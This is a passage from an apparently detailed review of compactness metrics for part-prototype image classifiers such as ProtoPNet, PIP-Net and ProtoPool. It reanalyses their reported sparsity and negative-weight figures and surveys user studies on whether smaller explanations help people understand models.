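On NICO, the model with a reported sparsity of 98.9% has more non-zero weights than the one with 60%. On CUB, PIP-Net and ProtoPNet have about the same number, but PIP-Net has 858 prototypes to ProtoPNet's 2,000, so each of its prototypes is connected to an average of about 3.3 species, compared with 1.4 for ProtoPNet. This lowers PIP-Net's corrected sparsity but arguably helps the reader, who has fewer prototypes to learn and about as many weights to follow. AwA2 is the only dataset on which PIP-Net's explanation has far fewer non-zero weights than ProtoPNet's.

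The results do not isolate the effect of PIP-Net's ban on negative weights. Schlinge and colleagues say that the ban does not harm accuracy, but they did not train a PIP-Net without it. PIP-Net also differs from the other models in its pretraining and in how it represents prototypes, so it could be the most accurate even if the ban lowers its accuracy.

### Why ProtoPNet's weights are so dense on AwA2

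ProtoPNet's table for AwA2 has 490 × 49 = 24,010 weights, and about 19,600 of them are non-zero. Each attribute therefore depends on about 400 prototypes on average, which is too many for a useful explanation. Roughly 205 of these have positive weights and 195 have negative weights.

The task is probably part of the cause. AwA2 assigns attributes to whole species, so all photographs of a species share the same labels, and a model can predict them by recognising the animal. A prototype that responds to zebras is evidence for stripes, hooves and every other attribute of zebras, and against every attribute they lack. ProtoPNet assigns each prototype to a single attribute, so it can use the zebra prototype for other attributes only through additional non-zero weights. ProtoPool can assign the same prototype to the slots of several attributes, which may be why its sparsity stays at 96% on the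 same task.

The multi-label margin loss may contribute too, but it can't be the whole explanation because ProtoPool also used it. This loss compares every present attribute with every absent one. A photograph with 20 of the 49 attributes gives 20 × 29 = 580 such pairs, and whenever the margin in a pair is too small, training raises the present attribute's score and lowers the absent one's. Schlinge and colleagues chose this loss because the alternatives tend to produce negative weights, but lowering the scores of absent attributes can also produce them. They also kept the strengths of the loss terms from the original papers, and an L1 penalty that suits images with one correct class may be too weak for this task.

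Schlinge and colleagues' adaptation of ProtoPNet's training to several labels has a further problem. For each attribute in a photograph, their printed formula pulls the image's patches towards a prototype of that attribute and pushes them away from the nearest prototype of any other attribute. In a photograph of a zebra, which has both stripes and hooves, the training term for hooves pulls a patch towards a hoof prototype, while the term for stripes can push the same patch away from it. These conflicting terms could make it harder to learn a clean prototype for either attribute, although Schlinge and colleagues consider the adaptation faithful to the original design.

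ProtoPNet's NPR of 0.95 adds little information beyond its sparsity. Adding a constant to all of a prototype's weights doesn't change the margin loss, just as it doesn't change a softmax, so the L1 penalty favours a constant that leaves about as many negative as positive weights to other attributes. An average prototype has 40 non-zero weights. If one is the positive weight for its own attribute and the other 39 are split evenly between negative and positive, the NPR is 19.5/20.5 = 0.95, which matches the reported value.

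Schlinge and colleagues suggest that shared prototypes may be more useful for multi-label tasks than for fine-grained ones with a single label. The results on Cars don't fit this well, because ProtoPool is slightly more accurate there than ProtoPNet, with almost the same sparsity and NPR and a tenth of the prototypes. On AwA2, ProtoPool's NPR of 0.24 has a standard deviation of 0.29, so some runs must have produced many more negative weights than others.

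### Does pruning help?

Pruning removed about 5% of ProtoPNet's prototypes on CUB, 9% on Cars, 5% on AwA2 and none on NICO. In Schlinge and colleagues' table, the NPR improves after pruning only on CUB, from 0.25 to 0.19 (standard deviations 0.19 and 0.13), and gets worse on the other three datasets. They nevertheless write that the NPR improves after pruning.

On NICO, the pruned models kept all 50 prototypes in every run, yet their sparsity is 5 points lower and their NPR is 0.05 higher. On the other datasets, the NPR changed by −0.06, +0.05 and +0.10. Because a change of similar size appeared on NICO, where no prototypes were removed, the improvement on CUB may not be due to pruning.

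The number of non-zero weights is even more revealing:

| Dataset | Non-zero weights before pruning | Non-zero weights after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | about 2,800 | about 3,400 |
| Cars | about 2,500 | about 4,300 |
| NICO | about 200 | about 225 |
| AwA2 | about 19,600 | about 18,800 |

Deleting prototypes cannot create non-zero weights, so the weights of the remaining prototypes must have changed, most likely in another round of fine-tuning. In the first version of the paper, Schlinge and colleagues inferred from the lower sparsity that the deleted prototypes had been linked to fewer classes than the remaining ones, which surprised them. That inference is unreliable if training also changed the remaining weights.

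The paper concludes from the drop in accuracy after pruning that background prototypes matter for classification. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points on CUB, 0.8 on Cars and 3.3 on AwA2, and rose slightly on NICO. These changes are small compared with the variation between runs. Comparing each pruned model with the original it came from would be a better test than comparing averages, but the paper gives only averages and standard deviations.

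There is some evidence that pruning removed the intended background prototypes, which should appear in many images. On CUB it deleted 108 prototypes and lowered the local size by 86, which suggests that about 80% of the deleted prototypes were present in an average image, compared with 67% of all prototypes. But pruning barely changed how much background the explanations show. Schlinge and colleagues took the five highest-scoring prototypes for each image, highlighted the most relevant 5% of pixels for each prototype, and measured how much of the highlighted area lay outside the bird. Pruning lowered the average from 24.7% to 23.6%. They suspect that many prototypes mix bird and background, so there is no separate set of background prototypes to remove.

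The same measurement for the other models gives an awkward result for compactness:

| Model | Global size, CUB | Highlighted area outside the bird |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 25% |
| PIP-Net | 858 | 60% |
| ProtoPool | 205 | 85% |

Among the three models, those with fewer prototypes have explanations that highlight the background more. A plausible reason is that sky, water and leaves appear with many species, so classes can easily share prototypes for them. However, three models are too few to establish a trend, and PIP-Net's top five may include foliage prototypes that have no class weights.

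### ProtoMask and the effect of cropping

Meinert and colleagues use QuanProto's definitions of global size, sparsity and NPR to evaluate ProtoMask, a variant of ProtoPNet. A separate segmentation model, such as SAM2, first divides the image into regions. ProtoMask crops the image to each region and processes each crop separately, so a prototype can match only what is inside one crop. This avoids a common problem with prototype explanations, where the heatmap marks a small patch even though the network also used the rest of the image.

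They trained the older models both on photographs cropped to the object and on whole photographs. ProtoMask started from whole photographs. These are the results on CUB, averaged over four runs:

| Model | Accuracy | Global size | Sparsity | NPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMask with SAM2 | 73.0% | 2,000 | 99.47% | 0.01 |
| ProtoPNet, cropped | 68.6% | 2,000 | 99.36% | 0.16 |
| ProtoPNet, whole | 63.5% | 2,000 | 83.77% | 0.82 |
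| ProtoPool, cropped | 67.7% | 205 | 97.41% | 0.32 |
| ProtoPool, whole | 67.2% | 205 | 99.45% | 0.01 |
| PIP-Net, cropped | 74.4% | 1,029 | 99.06% | 0 |
| PIP-Net, whole | 71.8% | 575 | 99.73% | 0 |

Without cropping, ProtoPNet's non-zero weights rise from about 13 per species to about 325, and almost half of them are negative. ProtoPool's non-zero weights fall instead, and its negative weights nearly disappear, while its accuracy stays almost the same. ProtoPool's sparsity and NPR on birds therefore aren't fixed properties of the model, although Schlinge and colleagues had taken its low sparsity and high NPR on CUB as signs that it struggles to find meaningful shared prototypes for birds.

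The numbers for the cropped models also changed when the same research group repeated the experiment. On CUB, ProtoPool's NPR is 0.54 in the QuanProto paper and 0.32 here, and PIP-Net's global size is 858 there and 1,029 here. On Cars, PIP-Net's global size is much closer, at 514 there and 496 here.

ProtoMask's sparsity and NPR are among the best in the comparison, but its prototypes are harder to interpret. Meinert and colleagues scored how consistently each prototype's highlighted area covers the same annotated body parts. ProtoMask scored 6%, compared with 47% for the cropped ProtoPNet. The researchers attribute this to the segmentation model, which rarely isolates the same small part in different photographs, so many prototypes cover large areas of the bird. Neither sparsity nor NPR reflects this problem, because both depend only on the weights.

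Segmentation quality also affects accuracy. With SLIT, a segmentation model that divides images more finely, ProtoMask's accuracy on CUB drops to 60.1%, while its sparsity (99.44%) and NPR (0.02) hardly change.

### Compactness in other evaluations

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) introduce ProtoFM in *Tell me why*. ProtoFM learns prototypes on top of a visual foundation model, a large network pretrained on many images. They leave that network unchanged and train only about a million additional parameters. They measure compactness with global and local size but do not list sparsity or NPR among their metrics. They adapt both sizes to FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds with exact labels for the beak, eye, foot, tail and wing, so the values are not directly comparable with QuanProto's.

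ProtoFM limits the size of its explanations during training. For each image it multiplies every similarity score by the matching class weight, which gives the prototype's contribution to each class. It then penalises

(sum of the contributions)² / (sum of their squared values)

where the upper sum ignores signs. Five equal contributions of 1 give 25/5 = 5. If one contribution is 4.96 and four are 0.01, the total is still 5 but the result is only 1.02. The penalty thus works as a soft count of the prototypes that matter. It also acts on contributions to actual images, so a large weight on a prototype that never appears costs nothing.

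ProtoFM's class weights cannot be negative, so its NPR would be 0, but its prototypes may still lower a class score. The printed formula calculates a prototype's presence by averaging its highest cosine similarities, which can be negative. An average of −0.2 multiplied by a weight of 3 would take 0.6 off the class score. The accompanying text instead describes averaging softmax assignments, which are never negative, so whether a prototype can lower a score depends on which version the code uses.

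*From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Sae-Chew and colleagues, 2025) presents ProtoScore, a framework focused on time series. If ProtoScore's total number of prototypes included unused ones, PIP-Net's total on NICO would be 2,048 instead of 214.

| Evaluation | Global size | Local size | Sparsity | NPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | Prototypes with a non-zero weight | Score above 0.1 and a non-zero weight | Yes | No |
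| QuanProto | Same, adapted for ProtoPool | Score above a tenth of the image's highest, no weight check in the formula | Yes | Yes |
| ProtoMask | As in QuanProto | No | As in QuanProto | As in QuanProto |
| ProtoFM | Adapted to FunnyBirds | Adapted to FunnyBirds | No | No |
| ProtoScore | Total number, normalised | No | No | No |

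## Whether people understand smaller explanations better

The case for all four metrics is that people can hold only so much in mind at once, so smaller explanations take less effort and are easier to understand. The limit on memory is the best-established part of this argument. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller argued that people can keep about seven items in working memory. An item can be large, though, if a person already knows it as a unit. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA.

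Miller's limit is hard to turn into a maximum number of prototypes because people group features differently. An experienced birdwatcher may see a red crest and a black mask as a single pattern, while a beginner sees two separate parts. Prototype explanations also stay on the screen, so users don't have to memorise them.

*Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) raises a related objection, that many explanation methods assume users can do a lot of demanding analysis. It recommends prototypes because, according to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, people classify things by comparing them with a typical example. This supports showing prototypes but doesn't establish how many to show. Rosch's typical examples also stand for whole categories, such as a typical bird, while a part-prototype shows only a wing or a beak.

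"Understanding" can mean several things too. A user may be able to predict the model's output, follow that output when it is right, or notice when it is wrong. Someone can be good at one of these and bad at another, so it matters which one a study measured.

### Recent studies test prototypes one at a time

The user studies of 2025 and 2026 mostly examine whether individual prototypes or concepts make sense to people. For *DisParQ* (2026), 120 people answered 42 questions each. In half of the questions, they rated how consistently a prototype's patches showed the same part. In the other half, they saw a prototype next to a new image with four marked regions and picked the region where they thought the model had found the prototype. In *ConEx* (2026), which kept ten concepts for every class, 58 participants judged whether concepts were recognisable and described them briefly. In *ProDG* (2026),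 participants chose which of two explanations better matched an image, where one explanation came from randomly selected classes.

These tasks can reveal confusing prototypes, but they don't compare a short explanation with a long one.

Language models are a cheap but possibly unreliable substitute for people in that comparison. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) re-examines tests in which a language model predicts a classifier's output with the help of an explanation. Unless the prompts were anonymised, scores with concept explanations overlapped strongly with scores without any explanation. If a language model can do about as well without the explanation, its score is weak evidence of whether a shorter one would help a person. The direct evidence on size therefore comes from older experiments, most of which used rules, price models or named concepts instead of prototypes.

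### Longer explanations take more time

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed data from the 367 who met their criteria, which mainly meant passing practice questions. Participants read rules about the food or medicine that imaginary aliens needed, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One rule might recommend dairy or vegetables for a grumpy alien on a rainy day. Participants then worked out a recommendation, checked a given one, or decided whether changing one fact would make a difference.

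The researchers varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10), the number of terms in each line's output (2 or 5), the number of newly defined concepts (1, 3 or 5) and how often a condition recurred (2 to 5 times). The table shows how much each addition increased the time taken by people who answered correctly.

| Addition | Medicine version | Recipe version |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
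| One more output term per line | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both versions, while repetition had no significant effect in either. The paper is inconsistent about length. According to the text, length had a significant effect only for recipes, but the results table indicates medicines instead.

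People took about 8 to 9 seconds longer when the explanation had ten lines instead of two. In the same experiment, they took 14 to 21 seconds longer when asked whether a changed fact would make a difference than when asked for a recommendation. The task therefore affected their time more than the explanation's length did.

None of these additions significantly affected accuracy. Participants who took the time they needed did about as well with ten lines as with two. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this made any difficulty show up as slower responses rather than more errors. People in a hurry might have made more mistakes with the longer rules.

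If the results carry over to image classifiers, a new prototype should take a reader more effort than another weight on a familiar one. Global size would then matter more than sparsity. But the comparison is loose, because the aliens' concepts were verbal definitions and participants had to use all of them to reach an answer.

Self-reports also support the link between size and effort. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023), participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on mental workload, after seeing explanations of different complexity. Their reported workload rose with complexity. The paper tested understanding against a different property, distortion, which is the inaccuracy that simplifying introduces. Simplifying an explanation can make it easier to read but less accurate.

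### Predicting a model, following it and catching its errors

The largest experiments on size are in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. In the first three, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its output. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features listed, and the two-feature and eight-feature models made the same predictions for nearly all of them. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

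In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

- **Predicting the model.** People who saw the weights of the two-feature model came closest to its predictions.
- **Following the model.** Their own estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. They would have done better to follow it, since its estimates were more accurate than theirs.
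- **Catching errors.** People who saw the weights were worse at correcting a large mistake, whether the model had two features or eight.

The model overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. It added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra ones raised its estimate by $700,000. Surprisingly, people who could see that weight gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't.

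A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave similar results. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. It returned in the fourth experiment, which used only the two-feature model, but a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself.

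This part of the study is about showing people the weights, not about how many weights there are. A small model was easier for people to predict, but the number of features did not appear to have much effect on whether they caught errors.

The best evidence for compactness comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned. In the first two experiments, people who saw all the weights of the eight-feature model were worse at predicting its output than the other groups, including those who saw no weights. They also made larger errors in their own price estimates. Two to eight features is close to the range of local sizes that Nauta and colleagues reported for PIP-Net.

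However, the eight-feature model also had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, to correct for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention that this weight may have confused people or looked like a mistake. It resembles the weight on glowing leaves in the cardinal example, which also corrects another score and is easy to misread. Because the number of weights and their signs changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

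### How many concepts people will accept

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested larger explanations on 125 Mechanical Turk workers. Each participant saw ten photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms. Three groups ticked which concepts were present in each photograph, from a list of 8, 16 or 32 depending on the group. The interface used the ticks to calculate scores for four possible classes, and participants then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

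| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts recognised | Model output predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| 10 example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people took longer and overlooked more of what was in the picture. They spent less time on each concept, 1.4 seconds instead of 2.2, so they may have been rushing. But the accuracy of the predictions barely changed.

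People may still reason less well with 32 concepts than with 8. For the concept groups, a computer calculated the class scores from the participants' ticks, and the last column shows how often the highest-scoring class was correct. Longer lists may also have made each missed concept matter less. Recognition got worse as the list grew, but the results don't show whether people can follow the sum.

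Participants then chose their preferred size after seeing how many of the model's predictions each size explained correctly. Eight concepts got 28% of the votes, 16 got 33%, 32 got 21% and 64 got 6%, which leaves 12% for the smallest option, four. Most people were willing to read more for a more accurate explanation, though one participant wrote "the lesser, the better". Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts. They add that developers looking for faults might accept longer explanations than these participants, who knew little about machine learning.

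Other researchers now use these figures as design targets. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) treats 32 concepts as a strict upper bound and reports that most of its own explanations have at most 8, the size it describes as best for human accuracy. The preference data somewhat support a limit, but the accuracy data barely do, because 8 concepts beat 32 by only 1.2 percentage points and the standard deviations across participants were above 20 points.

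The limit of 32 applies to a single explanation, so it is closer to local size, or to the number of non-zero weights per class, than to global size. A PIP-Net with 495 prototypes could use well under 32 of them for nearly every photograph.

### Shorter rules are not always more convincing

People may find an explanation easy to use without finding it convincing. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, call a model comprehensible if people make few mistakes when they apply it, and plausible if they are likely to accept it. A rule that identifies elephants by their trunks is short and works well, but some people may find a rule more convincing if it describes elephants more fully by also mentioning their size, grey skin, tusks and big ears.

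Their five experiments collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. To test the effect of length, the researchers showed participants a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases, and asked them to rate which was more plausible. The 158 pairs dealt with traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. The researchers found no preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four domains people preferred the longer ones.

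Participants weren't experts and were instructed not to check the facts, so the ratings measure first impressions. The preference for longer rules could also be a mistake. Fürnkranz and colleagues relate it to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, although this is impossible. If so, people might trust a long explanation more than they should.

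They also describe an earlier experiment by Huysmans and colleagues in which larger models made people's answers slower, less accurate and less confident. The two results are compatible because Huysmans and colleagues measured how well people could use a model, not how convincing they found it.

### Prototype models in front of users

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first human studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree using *HIVE*, their set of tests for visual explanations. Each test of each method had 50 participants from Mechanical Turk. For the prototype models, all the images showed birds, and participants did not see the species names.

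Both explanations were too complex to show in full. ProtoPNet gives ten prototypes for each predicted class, with heatmaps, similarity scores and weights, so the researchers removed most of the technical details. The ProtoTree they used had 511 decision points and up to ten steps per image, which overwhelmed people in a pilot study. Participants therefore saw the model's earlier decisions and made only the last two themselves, judging whether each prototype was present in the image. Their answers led to one of four classes.

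One test used only images the model had classified correctly, and participants had to pick the right class from four. In another, they saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct.

| Model | Right class chosen out of four | Correct predictions believed | Incorrect predictions believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 33.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% |

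In the first test, where guessing would give 25%, people did little better than that on ProtoTree, even with only two prototypes left to judge. Differences between their judgments and the model's about which parts look alike seem a more likely reason than the tree format. The correlation between their similarity ratings and ProtoTree's scores was 0.06, which is close to no relationship, whereas participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly.

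Participants also believed more than half of the incorrect predictions from both models. For ProtoTree, they believed incorrect predictions almost as often as correct ones. A local explanation of ten steps or fewer was therefore not enough to help them catch errors. But we can't conclude that ProtoPNet's larger explanation is better, because the two models were tested with different displays and tasks.

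Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise HIVE for testing only two prototype models on one dataset, hiding the similarity scores, and using rectangular image patches, which can include areas the model did not respond to. Their study, also run on Mechanical Turk, covers six prototype models trained on birds, cars and seven groups of cats and dogs. The models include Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes can change shape, and SPARROW, a variant with extra training terms meant to make prototypes more distinct.

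In the first two experiments below, participants compared two options at a time and could accept both or neither. In the first, they judged whether a prototype showed a relevant, identifying part of its subject. In the second, they judged whether a prototype resembled the region the model had matched to it. In the third experiment, participants saw the ten highest-scoring prototypes for an image and guessed which class the model had chosen.

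| Model | Prototype accepted | Similarity accepted | Decision predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

For every model, people rejected the claimed similarity more often than they accepted it. ProtoPNet's 40.4% is hard to reconcile with the 96.0% of decisions that people predicted correctly. Each prototype came with a confidence level and a number for its class, so participants could choose the number with the most support without looking at the pictures, which probably explains the difference. The test therefore shows that they understood the scoring, but not necessarily the parts.

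ProtoPool's 48.8% is evidence against using global size to measure understandability. It has only 202 prototypes for birds, about a tenth as many as ProtoPNet, yet people found its decisions much harder to predict. Davoodi and colleagues attribute this to classes sharing prototypes, which is how ProtoPool keeps its global size small. Each prototype came with three class numbers instead of one, so participants had to weigh up 30 numbers instead of 10, and in that sense ProtoPool's explanations were larger.

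The test also favored ProtoPool by including only images for which the top ten prototypes alone led to the same decision as the whole model. For birds, this was true of 12% of ProtoPool's decisions, and of only 39% even with the top 100 prototypes.

Nauta and Seifert describe a small study by Sinhamahapatra and colleagues with a similar pattern. Participants who saw a set of prototypes guessed the class correctly 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree, which also shares prototypes between classes.

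While preparing their experiments, Davoodi and colleagues also noticed that a TesNet with seven prototypes, one for each group of cats and dogs, reached about 88% accuracy even though its prototypes bore very little resemblance to the regions they matched. A classifier can label an image correctly as long as the image is closer to the right prototype than to the others, and with so few prototypes this can happen even when the two don't look alike to a person. The researchers did not measure the effect systematically, but it is consistent with the concern behind the "sun or dog" task.

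### No study has isolated the four metrics

In the experiments that varied size directly, smaller explanations saved time and effort. They made it easier to recognise the listed concepts and, in the apartment study, to predict the model's output. They didn't lead people to follow good advice more closely or catch more errors.

No published study appears to have varied global size, sparsity or the share of negative weights while keeping the prototypes the same. Davoodi and colleagues compared models that differ in both prototypes and size. Wong and colleagues came closest for sparsity, because they compared dense and sparse final layers that used the same network features. Participants on Mechanical Turk saw five randomly chosen features that a layer used for a class, with their weights, and had to pick the image to which the model gave the highest probability for that class. Wong and colleagues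 took people's success with the sparse layer as evidence that this layer reflects the model's reasoning. But since everyone saw five features, the study tested how well a few features represent each layer, not whether people understand a short list better than a long one.

A cleaner experiment would be easy to construct for a two-class softmax model. Adding a constant to both of a prototype's weights doesn't change the probabilities, so researchers could show each group a different version of the same model, varying only the signs of the weights or only the number of zero weights. To vary global size, they could merge exact duplicate prototypes. As in the apartment study, any difference between the groups would then come from the presentation.

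### Size as one measure among several

Nauta and Seifert write that compactness alone is insufficient for judging an explanation, because people must also be able to interpret the prototypes. They interpret the poor results in HIVE similarly, and expect people to predict prototype models better once the images locate the parts more precisely and show each prototype as several patches instead of one. They also suggest that future research compare a dense layer, a sparse layer and a tree with the same prototypes.

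This is a good reply to anyone who would reject the metrics because a compact model was confusing. ProtoTree's low score in HIVE, for example, may be due more to poor matches than to the length of its paths. The reply also fits the evidence on effort, since a shorter list is quicker to read even if it isn't enough for understanding.

It doesn't establish how much a lower number helps when everything else stays the same. Nauta and Seifert suggest showing several patches per prototype, which gives users more to look at, although none of the four metrics would count the extra images. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) adds prototypes to make the explanation clearer. Users flag a prototype that seems to mix two concepts and sort its patches into two groups. The method then splits the prototype in two, and users judge whether the new prototypes are more consistent. Each split increases the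 global size, so a user who finds the result clearer would have a better explanation with a worse score on that metric.
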